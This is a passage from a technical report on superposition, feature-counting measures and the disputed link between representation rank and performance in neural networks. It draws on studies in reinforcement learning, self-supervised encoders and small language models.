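4. Adjust W and b to minimise the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is an importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

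Before the offset and the ReLU, the readout for feature i equals

‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ.

The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference* from the other features, which is zero if their directions are perpendicular to wᵢ. Only m directions can all be perpendicular to each other, so for any further feature, the network can either drop it by shrinking wᵢ to zero or let wᵢ overlap with other directions, which causes some interference.

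Without the ReLU, storing features in overlapping directions never helps, and the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Adding the ReLU changes this if the features are sparse. In networks with 20 features and five hidden neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that the ReLU version also kept only five features when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

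A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, works through the smallest case, with two features and one neuron. Each feature is independently on with probability p. Suppose the neuron stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readouts are correct if neither feature is on or if only one is. If both are on, h is zero and the network reads them both as off, which gives an average squared error of 2p² in total. Storing f₁ alone and always reading f₂ as off gives an error of p. Overlap is therefore better when p is below 1/2. (If the readout guesses p for the dropped feature instead of 0, the cutoff falls to 1/3.)

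When p = 0.01, the ReLU readouts explain 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, no matter how rare the features are, because h varies equally with both. The participation ratio is 1 whether the neuron stores one feature or two.

With more neurons, the arrangements become more complex. Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72° from two of the others and 144° from the remaining two, so a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to two of the other readouts and −0.81 to the other two. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero. An offset of −0.31 would cancel the positive ones but also lower the correct readout from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this. With a squared length of 1.45 and an offset of −0.45, the readout is 1 for a strength of 1 but only 0.28 for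 a strength of 0.5.

One layer can drop some features and store others in overlapping directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model with eight neurons on 32 features of decreasing importance, each absent from 95% of inputs. The model kept 22 features and shrank the directions of the ten least important ones almost to zero. The layer's participation ratio can't exceed 8, so it couldn't have shown that the model kept 22 features.

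Later work has narrowed what counts as superposition. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the features' directions to overlap and a single readout to recover them all to a stated accuracy. Under this definition, a neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular axes, rotating the layer by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular. Their survey also describes models that have room to separate features but mix them within neurons because of their random starting weights.

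Sparsity only partly explains why features share dimensions. In a variant of the toy model with a quadratic loss, sharing dimensions lowers the loss only if the features' *kurtosis*, a measure of how much of their variance comes from rare large values, exceeds 3, its value for a Gaussian. An on/off feature meets this condition if it spends less than about 21% of the time in one of its two states. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

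### One spectrum for 500 features or 50

Suppose a layer with 50 dimensions stores 500 independent features, each with variance 1 and a direction of length 1. Its covariance matrix is WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. If the directions are spread evenly, in the sense that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, all 50 eigenvalues equal 10 and the participation ratio is 50. Suppose another layer keeps 50 of the features on separate axes and drops the other 450. Its eigenvalues all equal 1, and its participation ratio is also 50.

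The tenfold difference in variance isn't a reliable clue, because a network can store features at any scale. If the second layer stores its 50 features √10 times larger, the two layers have identical covariance matrices and therefore identical spectral estimates. The participation ratio of exactly 50 depends on the 500 directions being evenly spread. Random directions would give about 45.5.

Linear readouts distinguish the two layers only if we score each feature separately. Shi and colleagues show that any linear readout of 500 such features from 50 dimensions must leave at least 450 of the 500 units of variance unexplained. The best linear readouts of both layers reach this limit, so they explain 10% of the variance on average. However, the first layer's readout explains 10% of each feature's variance, while the second layer's explains all the variance of 50 features and none of the variance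 of the other 450.

The participation ratio can be far lower. Suppose exactly one of 500 equally likely features is active on each input, always at strength 1, and the features share ten dimensions. The participation ratio is 10 if the features' directions are spread evenly and sum to zero, and about 9.8 if they are random. In a layer of 768 neurons, this would look like severe collapse. The table compares this layer with one that has actually lost most of the features.

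| Layer | Participation ratio | Information about which feature is active, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 features share 10 dimensions | about 10 | 9.0 bits |
| 10 features on separate axes, 490 dropped | about 10 | 0.2 bits |

A readout can identify the active feature in the shared layer by choosing the direction closest to the activation vector. Among 500 random directions in ten dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 20° apart, which leaves a margin for noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every coordinate, the readout picks the wrong feature on about 0.4% of inputs. At 0.2, an average of 0.8 wrong directions are closer to the activation vector than the right one, so errors are common. This is consistent with the capacity formula for Gaussian noise, which gives the layer at most 9.0 bits at that noise level, barely enough to identify one of 500 features.

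With enough data and little noise, nearest-neighbour estimators measure how many features are active together, which can be far fewer than the layer stores. If only one feature is active at a time and its strength varies, the activations lie on 500 line segments that meet at the origin. Each segment is one-dimensional, so the intrinsic dimension away from the origin is 1. If k features are active at a time and the layer has at least k dimensions, the intrinsic dimension is generally k.

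### When sparse features can be recovered

The layer with ten dimensions works because only one feature is active at a time. With more active features, different combinations might produce the same activation vector. If two different combinations of at most k features do, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero. To rule this out when features can take either sign, every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions.

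Features that are never negative can sometimes be stored in fewer dimensions than there are features, as with the pair f₁ − f₂, but some combinations of them can't be recovered. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only one feature is active, the ReLU readout recovers it exactly at any strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer outputs zero, just as it does for an empty input. No readout can tell those two inputs apart, even though the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

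Uniqueness alone doesn't provide a practical way to find the active features. *Basis pursuit*, a method from compressed sensing, finds the feature strengths that reproduce the activation vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. Without noise, it recovers every combination of up to k features exactly if W nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse combination, a condition called *restricted isometry*. Suitable random matrices satisfy this condition when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k·ln(d/k), where d is the number of features.

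A single linear readout needs more dimensions. Their number must grow roughly with k² for the readout to recover the strengths of all features to a fixed accuracy for every combination of k active ones. With 10,000 features, raising k from 2 to 8 multiplies k² by 16 but k·ln(d/k) by only about 3.3. Both formulas omit constants, so neither shows whether 50 dimensions are enough for a particular set of 500 features. The survey also notes that the quadratic lower limit applies to the worst combination of features, and a linear readout may do better on average.

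Applying these guarantees to a trained network requires checking that its own directions satisfy the condition, since they may not even when random ones would. The directions must also be estimated from activations, which is a separate problem. Even if basis pursuit then recovers the features, this doesn't show that the network can use them, because its next layer performs a much simpler calculation.

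Superposition may fail if the features are active on most inputs. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. By their measure, the models used about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When the layer became narrower than that, the number of features fell with the number of neurons, and performance eventually collapsed. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks need the same features on nearly every input, so overlapping directions would interfere constantly. Low rank is much better evidence of damage in such a network than in one with sparse features.

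### Measures made for superposition

If the feature directions are known, we can calculate how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues define the *feature dimensionality* as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each feature in a pentagon scores 2/5. A feature that the network has dropped counts as 0. The scores never add up to more than the rank of W, so they show how features divide the available dimensions.

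Applying the formula to the report's three-bit encodings reveals two faults.

| Encoding | D for b₁ | D for b₂ | D for b₃ | Length of w₃ | Can a readout recover b₃ without noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (separate axes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B (third bit dropped) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| C (third bit at 1/100 scale) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | yes |
| D (all bits on one axis) | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1 | yes |

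Encoding C gets the same scores as A because the length of w₃ cancels out of the formula. A direction a million times shorter would also score 1 if it were perpendicular to the others. Bal therefore also checks the length of each direction, but a cutoff on length requires specifying a noise level, since C's third bit is readable only when noise is low. His printed formula makes the scoring problem worse by omitting the rescaling of wᵢ. A faint feature can then score 1 even if it overlaps with strong ones, whereas it would score close to 0 under the original definition.

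Encoding D has the opposite problem, since its third bit scores only 0.05 even though a nonlinear readout recovers it every time. Feature dimensionality measures how directions overlap and does not account for which features are active together or which readout will be used. Computing it also requires the true feature directions, which are known only in artificial models.

Bereska and colleagues developed a measure for networks whose features are unknown. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations using a larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most of those units inactive. Ideally each unit corresponds to one feature. The calculation gives each unit a share pᵢ, its total activation across the data divided by the total for all units. The *effective number of features* is then

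F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This is the entropy formula for effective rank, applied to the autoencoder's units instead of the layer's eigenvalues. The covariance matrix of N neurons can't have a rank above N, but F can be as large as the number of units in the autoencoder. If 500 equally active features share ten dimensions, an ideal autoencoder would give F = 500.

To test the measure F, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that represented 20 features with five neurons, then trained an autoencoder with 40 units on each model. F correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. This is good evidence that F can rank models by their degree of superposition, but a correlation doesn't show that its values are accurate.

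F is better understood as a summary of how evenly the network uses its features. It isn't meant to be a plain count when features are unequal. If ten features each account for 9% of the total activation and 490 others share the remaining 10%, F is about 20. Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but 20 neurons have only 20 perpendicular directions, too few for 500 features. A network could also lose hundreds of rare features with little effect on F.

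F also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Bereska and colleagues varied its size from half to 16 times the width of a 64-neuron layer. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the autoencoder grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising because the autoencoder was splitting single features into several units. A penalty of 10 suppressed real features. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical autoencoder settings and not treating F as an absolute count.

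Even with identical settings, a comparison may be unfair, because an autoencoder might find one network's features more easily than another's. In Bal's toy model, some features had a unit with a closely matching direction that never activated when the feature was present. This happened for 2 of 22 features in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Because F counts activations, it can miss such features. A fall in F can thus mean that the network has lost features or that the autoencoder has failed to find them.

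### Correlated features

The 500-feature examples assume either independent features or features that never occur together. Real features often occur together, and interference between them can help reconstruct them. If two features always have the same strength and a single neuron stores both with weights of 1/√2, a linear readout with the same weights recovers each feature exactly. Half of each recovered value comes from the feature's own signal and half from the other's interference. This requires neither a ReLU nor sparse features.

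Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. If the features' covariance matrix has a rank no higher than the number of neurons, a linear network can reconstruct all the features perfectly. After centring, the interference on feature i then equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, which is exactly the missing part of the signal. This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared entries of W sum to m, the number of neurons, compared with roughly d, the number of features, when the network relies on the ReLU to remove interference. Training with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, therefore favours this arrangement.

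Researchers tested the idea on text from Wikipedia. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a short stretch of text, and a toy model with a ReLU readout had to reproduce the list from a much narrower layer. Because the features were words, the researchers knew every feature and how often it occurred with the others. The twelve months formed a circle, which matched how often they appeared together in the data. January, for example, appears more often with December and February than with August. The months did not have perpendicular directions, but a linear readout still explained 98% of their variance.

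Both kinds of overlap can occur in one layer. Prieto and colleagues tested a model with 800 neurons, using a cutoff of 0.5 for the share of variance explained. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

A low participation ratio may accurately describe the data. If 500 features are all weighted sums of the same ten variables, ten dimensions can hold all their information. The layer's participation ratio then can't exceed 10, but nothing has been lost. When the features can be listed, as with words or labels, their own participation ratio is a useful baseline. If the layer's ratio is close to that baseline, there is little reason to suspect damage, although features with low variance barely affect the ratio and could still be missed.

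Correlation between features can also hide a loss of information. Elhage and colleagues found that if two features are correlated but not identical and the network has room for only one direction, it stores their sum and discards their difference. A readout can still predict each feature fairly well from the sum, but it can't recover which was stronger.

The word "Beatles" in the Wikipedia model showed a similar pattern. The readout explained more than half of the word's variance in ordinary text, but almost none when the word was the only one in the input. Much of the readout's apparent success therefore came from related words, such as the band members' surnames. Testing a feature on inputs that break its usual correlations can show whether a layer stores it in its own right.

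### Rank loss that forces features to overlap

A layer can have both low rank and superposition, because when it loses dimensions, the features it still represents may have to share those that remain. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, observed this in networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Such a network repeatedly mixes each node's activations with those of its neighbours, then pools all the nodes into one vector for the whole graph.

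In the main experiment by Pertl and colleagues, each graph was a chain of 20 nodes. Most nodes had one of 16 types, and the network had to report which types appeared on two adjacent nodes. They calculated a threshold rank for the pooled vectors by counting the singular values that were at least one ten-thousandth of the largest. They called a run collapsed if this rank was below the number of classes the network had learned. This report uses the word differently, because a run could meet their condition while the network still distinguished the classes.

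Some runs reached a rank of 16, the full width of the layer. In others the rank stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of learned classes, yet accuracy could remain high. With fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions can't all be independent, so some had to overlap. The networks could still separate classes by the sign and size of activations along shared directions.

Pertl and colleagues identify two reasons why training can get stuck at a low rank, one of which is the ReLU. If a neuron's input is negative for every graph, its output is always zero, and the layer loses that dimension entirely. Replacing the last ReLU with a leaky version, which passes on a small fraction of each negative input, made such dead neurons much less common.

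The other reason is that the loss is lower when different classes point in opposing directions. When three classes lie in a plane, 120° apart, the cosine between any two is −0.5. If one of them tilts out of the plane by 60°, its cosine with the other two rises to −0.25. This increases the loss, even though the new dimension might eventually be useful. Consistent with this explanation, the smallest singular values in some runs briefly rose and then fell back.

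But overlap doesn't prove that dimensions were scarce. In another experiment, networks had to detect combinations of rings of three, four, five and six nodes. Each layer had 16 neurons, which left ample room for four separate directions. Yet in one common architecture with average pooling, 87.8% of runs had at least one pair of ring features that were almost parallel at the node level (absolute cosine above 0.9). Many networks with overlapping features were highly accurate.

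Any estimate of rank should therefore be reported with a count of recoverable features. In the chain experiment, high accuracy showed that the learned classes could still be told apart after the layer lost dimensions. It didn't show that the layer had kept anything else about the graphs, such as the order of the nodes, because the task didn't require it.

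## Training experiments that track rank and performance

To show that low rank harms a network, an experiment would have to change the rank and nothing else that affects performance. Training experiments can't do this directly. Researchers can change the learning rate, the loss or the architecture, but each of these can affect rank and performance separately. Two networks may then differ in both, even if neither difference caused the other.

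The dispute over rank and performance started in reinforcement learning, and similar questions later came up for encoders trained without labels and for language models. The four 2026 studies below are preprints that have not gone through peer review.

### Falling rank in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. Many agents contain a *value network*, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring in a given situation. Nobody knows the correct values in advance, so the network trains on targets that it partly produces itself, a method called *bootstrapping*. Each target is the reward just received plus the future reward estimated by an earlier copy of the network.

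Kumar and colleagues tracked their threshold rank (the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the sum of all of them) in the second-to-last layer of value networks trained on Atari games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. In the offline experiments, the agent learned from a fixed record of earlier play. In the online experiments, it gathered new data as it learned, and the researchers varied how many weight updates it made per step of play.

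In the offline runs, the rank dropped after an initial period of learning, and the agents' scores generally dropped with it. On Atari, the rank often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 neurons. A dataset four times as large didn't prevent the drop. In the online runs, more updates per step of play led to an earlier drop in rank and worse scores.

Several controls show that this is more than a correlation. In grid worlds small enough to calculate the correct values, Kumar and colleagues tested how well a linear map from the layer could reproduce them. This is a fair test because the value network itself applies only a linear map after that layer. The error rose steadily as the rank fell, and by the end of training the map couldn't predict the correct values at all.

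Other controls suggested that bootstrapping caused the drop. The rank did not collapse when the networks learned to predict the rewards that actually followed, instead of their own estimates. It still dropped when each round of fitting started from fresh random weights, so poor starting weights inherited from earlier rounds can't explain the drop.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a mechanism for the fall in rank. In their simplified model, each round of fitting keeps a share g/(g + c) of a pattern in the targets, where g measures how easily the network learns the pattern and c is the strength of regularisation. With c = 1, a pattern with g = 9 keeps 90% of its size per round, and one with g = 1 keeps 50%. After ten rounds of fitting its own output, the network would have 35% of the first pattern and 0.1% of the second. New rewards enter every round of real training, so patterns don't fade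 this simply. Even with new rewards, Kumar and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the rank tends to fall over repeated rounds.

Finally, they added a penalty on the layer's singular values to counter the drop in rank, and this improved offline performance on Atari.

### A wider range of settings

In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether the link between rank and performance holds more generally. They used the same threshold rank on three sets of offline tasks: Atari, a collection of small diagnostic problems called bsuite, and the 3D environment DeepMind Lab.

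On Atari, they compared two sets of training runs. The narrow set used one algorithm and a small batch size, and varied the learning rate. Towards the end of training, agents with higher rank scored better, as Kumar's results suggest. The broad set added other models and a much larger range of settings, including 12 learning rates and 128 variations in things like the activation function, the amount of data and the use of extra losses. Here the positive relationship disappeared and almost reversed, so low rank no longer identified the poor agents.

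Confounding can explain this pattern. Suppose a high learning rate lowers the rank by silencing neurons and lowers the agent's score by making its estimates unstable. If only the learning rate varies, rank and score fall together even if rank has no effect on the score. Adding agents with a different activation function that raises the rank without changing the score weakens the correlation, because rank now also varies for a reason unrelated to performance. Gulcehre and colleagues list the task, architecture and training settings as possible common causes, and allow for unmeasured ones.

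The researchers also changed the rank in several ways. Some activation functions raised it, as did an extra loss that compares each observation with a randomly altered copy, but neither change necessarily improved performance. Agents that only imitated recorded actions had a higher rank than agents that learned values, but they were less robust to perturbed inputs during testing.

Rank may affect performance even when the two are uncorrelated, because confounding can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Gulcehre and colleagues did find a strong relationship in some settings, particularly for standard value networks with ReLU activations after many updates on a fixed dataset. They object to treating rank as a general indicator of performance when other factors vary.

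They also found that the meaning of a low rank depends on when it occurs, because it can appear both in a healthy agent early in training and in a failing agent much later. In the first phase of training, the agent learns simple behaviours and the rank drops to a very low value. In the second, it learns more complex behaviours that earn higher rewards. Sometimes a third phase follows, in which the network loses capacity and performs poorly. They concluded that bootstrapping alone could not explain the drop in rank.

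Researchers in different fields expect low rank to have opposite effects on performance. Huh and colleagues argued in 2021 that low rank improves the performance of image classifiers because it favours simple solutions.

### Rank and the ability to keep learning

Later research on *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn new things, supports a weaker version of the original claim. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. As the networks got worse at learning new tasks, their effective rank fell, but more of their neurons also became inactive and their weights grew. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2023) compared several proposed explanations, including low feature rank, and found that none accounted for the loss in every setting.

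Falling rank is therefore a useful warning sign in long training runs with changing targets, but it isn't an established cause. Plasticity also differs from the information a network currently retains, since a network may have everything it needs for its present task and still be slow to learn the next one. Kumar's grid-world test partly tested plasticity because it measured whether the current features could support a new set of correct values.

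### Why self-supervised learning needed a rank measure

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data, often by giving two versions of the same input similar representations. Giving every input the same representation would satisfy this goal perfectly, so training also needs something to keep different inputs distinct, such as a loss that pushes their representations apart or one that keeps the variance high. Even then, a network may use only a few of its available directions. Researchers call this *dimensional collapse*, although this form of spectral concentration doesn't always mean that information is lost.

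Sun and colleagues trained LeWorldModel, one of their control models, on four simulated tasks. They counted a run as collapsed if differences between inputs made up less than 5% of the encoder's summed squared activations. All ten runs trained without a loss to keep inputs apart collapsed. These models succeeded at 24.1% of control attempts, only slightly more often than untrained models, which succeeded at 21.5%.

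Garrido and colleagues introduced RankMe to help choose between self-supervised encoders without labels. Finding the best of fifty encoders trained with different settings would normally require a labelled dataset and a separate readout for each encoder, but RankMe needs only the encoders' activations. The reasoning is that a linear readout's outputs can't span more dimensions than the representation it reads, so an encoder with very low rank can't support a task that needs many independent outputs.

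High rank is therefore at most a necessary condition for such tasks, because a representation may have many directions irrelevant to the task, as in the encoder that Santoso and colleagues constructed for their proof.

### Equal ranks with very different recall

Santoso and colleagues tested text encoders that receive a sentence with errors and should preserve the clean version. In the comparison from the start of the report, one encoder learned mainly to match internal vectors and the other to predict the clean text. For each of 40,000 corrupted validation sentences, they looked for the closest match among the encoder's representations of 40,000 clean sentences. Given the correct sentence length, the vector-matching encoder found the right sentence 13.46% of the time and the text-predicting encoder 98.80%. Their effective ranks were nearly equal, at 15.76 and 15.82 respectively.

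These ranks describe vectors averaged over all positions in a sentence. At single positions, the ranks were 15.76 and 33.04, a twofold difference that was not visible after averaging. The training recipes also differed. The vector-matching encoder had an extra loss for agreement between versions and three times the weight on the term that spreads out the representations. Its text-prediction loss trained only the output layer and had no direct effect on the encoder.

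The other encoders in the series show more clearly that rank mattered little once the encoder learned to predict text. The recall figures below use the encoder's own estimate of sentence length, while the ranks and character errors use the true length.

| Training recipe | Effective rank, averaged over positions | Effective rank, single positions | Recall | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
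| Matches vectors | 15.76 | 15.76 | 6.31% | 87.50% |
| Predicts text, no spreading term | 4.79 | 9.72 | 97.34% | 21.38% |
| Predicts text, weak spreading term | 15.82 | 33.04 | 98.80% | 23.09% |
| Predicts text, stronger spreading term | 36.06 | 65.11 | 99.19% | 22.51% |
| Predicts text, no spreading term and no loss for agreement between versions | 83.59 | 126.10 | 99.30% | 21.63% |

The averaged rank varied more than seventeenfold among the four text-predicting encoders, but their recall varied by only two percentage points. The encoder with the lowest rank had the lowest character error rate. Santoso and colleagues trained each encoder with one random seed, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

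They also ran a more controlled comparison of four encoders. Two predicted the clean text and two matched vectors. All four used the same weight on the spreading term and no other losses. In each pair, one encoder applied the spreading term to averaged vectors and the other applied it to single positions. They corrupted the sentences with markers that a fixed rule could remove, so the input always determined the clean text. They also supplied the correct length.

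The text-predicting encoders found the right sentence 99.985% and 99.980% of the time, while the vector-matching encoders managed 0.52% and 0.75%. Because the training recipes were closely matched, this is much stronger evidence that the choice of training target caused the difference. It doesn't show that rank is irrelevant, though, because the successful encoders also had higher ranks (55.08 and 114.14, compared with 5.36 and 3.68). The comparison with matched ranks used different recipes.

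Low rank and poor recall don't prove that the encoder with a rank of 3.68 lost all the information. Its averaged vectors shared a component with a length of about 543, while the variance of each coordinate was only about 0.0004, so two such vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Their cosine similarity typically differed from 1 by less than a millionth, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

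Santoso and colleagues subtracted the shared component and repeated the test. Recall on clean sentences rose from 0.76% to 100%, so the encoder represented clean sentences differently from one another, though the differences were very small. On corrupted sentences, recall rose only from 0.75% to 1.58%. The differences were too small or too inconsistent for this similarity measure to identify most sentences after corruption. A trained readout might have recovered more, but the researchers didn't train one for this comparison.

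### Raising rank and success together

A large component shared by all inputs was also the main problem in the models that Sun and colleagues studied. At the start of training, differences between inputs made up only about 0.01% of the encoder's summed squared activations. The usual losses acted on the output of a *projector*, a small network that processed the encoder's output. The projector subtracted the average of each batch, so the shared component had no effect on those losses, and they did not train the encoder to shrink it.

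SADL adds a loss directly to the encoder when the encoder's output varies too little between inputs. In the LeWorldModel runs prone to collapse, the usual loss left five of ten models collapsed and the other five degraded. With SADL, none collapsed, and mean success rose from 31.9% to 65.0%. The median effective rank of the encoder rose from 14.5 to 52.7.

This is good evidence that the added loss helps, but the loss changed more than the rank. It also raised the share of activation due to differences between inputs from about 3% to 99%. Measurements from INTACT, another control model, suggest that this share may have mattered more than the rank. After a full pass through the data without SADL, INTACT succeeded 40.5% of the time with an effective rank of 17.0. After a quarter of a pass with SADL, it succeeded 82.6% of the time with a rank of 28.7, and differences between inputs already made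 up 96% of the activation. Over the rest of the pass, the rank nearly doubled to 52.4 and success rose to 94.9%. Because training continued throughout, these figures can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the rank.

The pooled results can also mislead. Sun and colleagues combined SADL with VISReg, SIGReg and QQWorld, three existing methods of spreading the projector's outputs. The table gives averages over three runs of LeWorldModel trained on all four tasks together.

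| Spreading method | SADL added? | Encoder effective rank | Control success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISReg | no | 13.7 | 47.7% |
| SIGReg | no | 15.7 | 37.2% |
| QQWorld | no | 15.8 | 32.9% |
| VISReg | yes | 48.0 | 71.6% |
| SIGReg | yes | 54.0 | 63.0% |
| QQWorld | yes | 54.5 | 68.4% |

Across all six rows, effective rank and success have a correlation of 0.91, but this strong correlation comes from the difference between adding SADL and leaving it out. VISReg had the lowest rank and the highest success both with and without SADL, so using effective rank to choose a spreading method would have meant rejecting the best one. Three methods are too few to show that lower rank helps.

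Without SADL, LeWorldModel's encoder had a median effective rank of 17.3 with one software routine for computing attention and 14.5 with another, but average success was about 32% with both. This is weak evidence that the lower rank was harmless, because both groups performed poorly, with success rates closer to the 21.5% of an untrained model than to the 65.0% achieved with SADL. Success also varied more between runs when rank was lower, with the standard deviation rising from 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points.

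INTACT is a better example of success that doesn't depend on rank. With SADL, its projector's effective rank was 39.8 under VISReg and 53.1 under SIGReg, but the success rates were nearly equal, at 95.4% and 95.6%.

### A harmful collapse that added losses did not repair

*Force without transmission*, dated October 2026, reports a case where low rank accompanied clear damage. The experiments used small language models with 12 or 24 blocks. *Skip connections* in these models carry each token's representation past a block's calculations, so the next block receives both the original representation and the block's changes to it. After 1,500 steps of normal training, the researchers gradually reduced the strength of these connections from 1 to 0.02.

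Without strong skip connections, the attention layers repeatedly averaged the token representations together until they pointed in nearly the same direction. The researchers measured the stable rank across tokens in the last block, after subtracting the mean, and counted a network as collapsed if this rank fell below 1.5. The collapsed networks' predictions were barely better than guessing from word frequencies alone.

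The added losses failed because their gradients did not reach the weights that needed to change. Attention selects which earlier tokens to use. If all tokens have similar representations, selecting a different one doesn't change the result, so there is no gradient to improve the selection. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the gradient on the weights that direct attention was below 0.000001 in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks.

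One of the added losses had a gradient about 9% as large as the main task's, and it mostly affected the early blocks. By the end, the rank was 8 to 9 in the first block but only 1.6 to 2.7 in the middle one, because the later blocks averaged the tokens together again. None of the attempted repairs raised the last block's rank enough to count as recovery, so we can't tell from them whether a higher rank would have restored performance.

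The difference from SADL is easier to understand in terms of gradients than rank. Sun and colleagues prove that their loss strengthens weak directions in the encoder but has no gradient when all representations are exactly equal. The loss acts directly on the encoder and can repair a near-collapse while some variation remains. In the language models, the gradient had to pass through many collapsed blocks.

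When the researchers increased the strength of the skip connections back to 1, at the same rate as they had reduced it, the rank of all 18 networks recovered to at least half the healthy value. But recovery required a much higher strength than the one at which the collapse had begun. Only 7 of the 18 networks recovered at a strength of 0.1, where all of them had been healthy as the strength was reduced.

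The language models' performance recovered less than their rank. In all 42 networks that regained their rank after various restorations, the prediction loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network at the same step. Some of this gap may reflect training time lost during the collapse. In another test, a short burst of training at a very high learning rate lowered the rank without weakening the skip connections. After bursts at 16 times the normal rate, all eight networks regained their rank without treatment, but their loss remained 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of copies trained without the burst.

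The experiment shows that weakening skip connections can cause both low rank and poor prediction. It doesn't show how much of the damage came from the low rank itself, because a weaker skip connection also removes the direct path that carries each token's information forward. In the learning-rate test, the initial prediction loss also tracked recovery times better than the gradient measurement did (correlations of 0.79 and −0.10, respectively).

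### Low rank before a skill appears

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) describes a drop in rank before a network succeeds at a task. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. At regular intervals, he computed RankMe for the final layer on 200 examples of each task and measured the network's accuracy.

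RankMe dropped sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, which finds the remainder after a division, the minimum was about 2 at every network size. This is plausible because two dimensions are enough to arrange the possible remainders in a circle. For multiplication, the minimum was higher in larger networks.

For the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the minimum came before the network reached 50% accuracy in all 54 combinations of task, network size and random seed that Billa tested. He classed these tasks as hard because they took thousands of steps to learn, and the minimum occurred within the first thousand steps for every task, so this order was almost guaranteed. Among tasks of similar difficulty, RankMe predicted the order in which the network learned them no better than chance.

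On a set of logic puzzles, the RankMe of the larger language model Pythia-2.8B reached a minimum at step 32, but the model's accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000 and reached 50% only at step 143,000. Here too, the early minimum doesn't give a useful estimate of when the skill will appear.

Billa also trained linear readouts to predict the correct output token from the final layer. At the last checkpoint before the smallest network reached 50% accuracy on two-digit addition, it got 43% of answers right, while the readout got 75% of tokens right. He interprets such gaps as a sign that the information is present before the network can use it.

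But these scores aren't directly comparable, because the network had to produce the whole answer correctly, while the readout was scored on each token separately. If a readout gets each of three digits right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 42% of the time. That is almost the same as the network's score, so this example may not show any hidden information. The gap for copying five digits is harder to explain this way. The readout scored 81% per token on that task, which would give about 35% for a whole sequence under the same assumption, but the network scored 0%.

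Some readouts scored well even on networks with random weights, so a high score doesn't always reflect something learned in training. The scores also come from just before the network acquired each skill, when RankMe had usually started to recover, so they don't show that the answer was readable at the lowest rank.

After the networks had learned modular arithmetic, their middle layers regained rank but their final layer stayed compressed. This is the clearest evidence that low rank can coexist with a working network. Billa also froze individual layers during the early drop in rank to test whether the drop affected later learning. The results changed with the random seed, so they don't show whether the drop helps, harms or merely accompanies learning.

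### Rank as a cause

Rescaling a neuron can lower the participation ratio without changing any output, so a low ratio can't by itself make a network perform worse. Any harm must come from something that sometimes accompanies low rank, such as lost distinctions between inputs, inactive neurons or gradients that no longer reach the right weights.

The experiments support the view that low rank is not always harmful, because raising it did not always help. SADL raised rank and improved control, but the extra losses that Gulcehre and colleagues tested often raised rank without improving performance. The spreading term in the text encoders raised rank from about 5 to 36 with almost no change in recall. There is stronger evidence that particular training conditions, such as very weak skip connections or a loss that doesn't keep inputs apart, cause failure.

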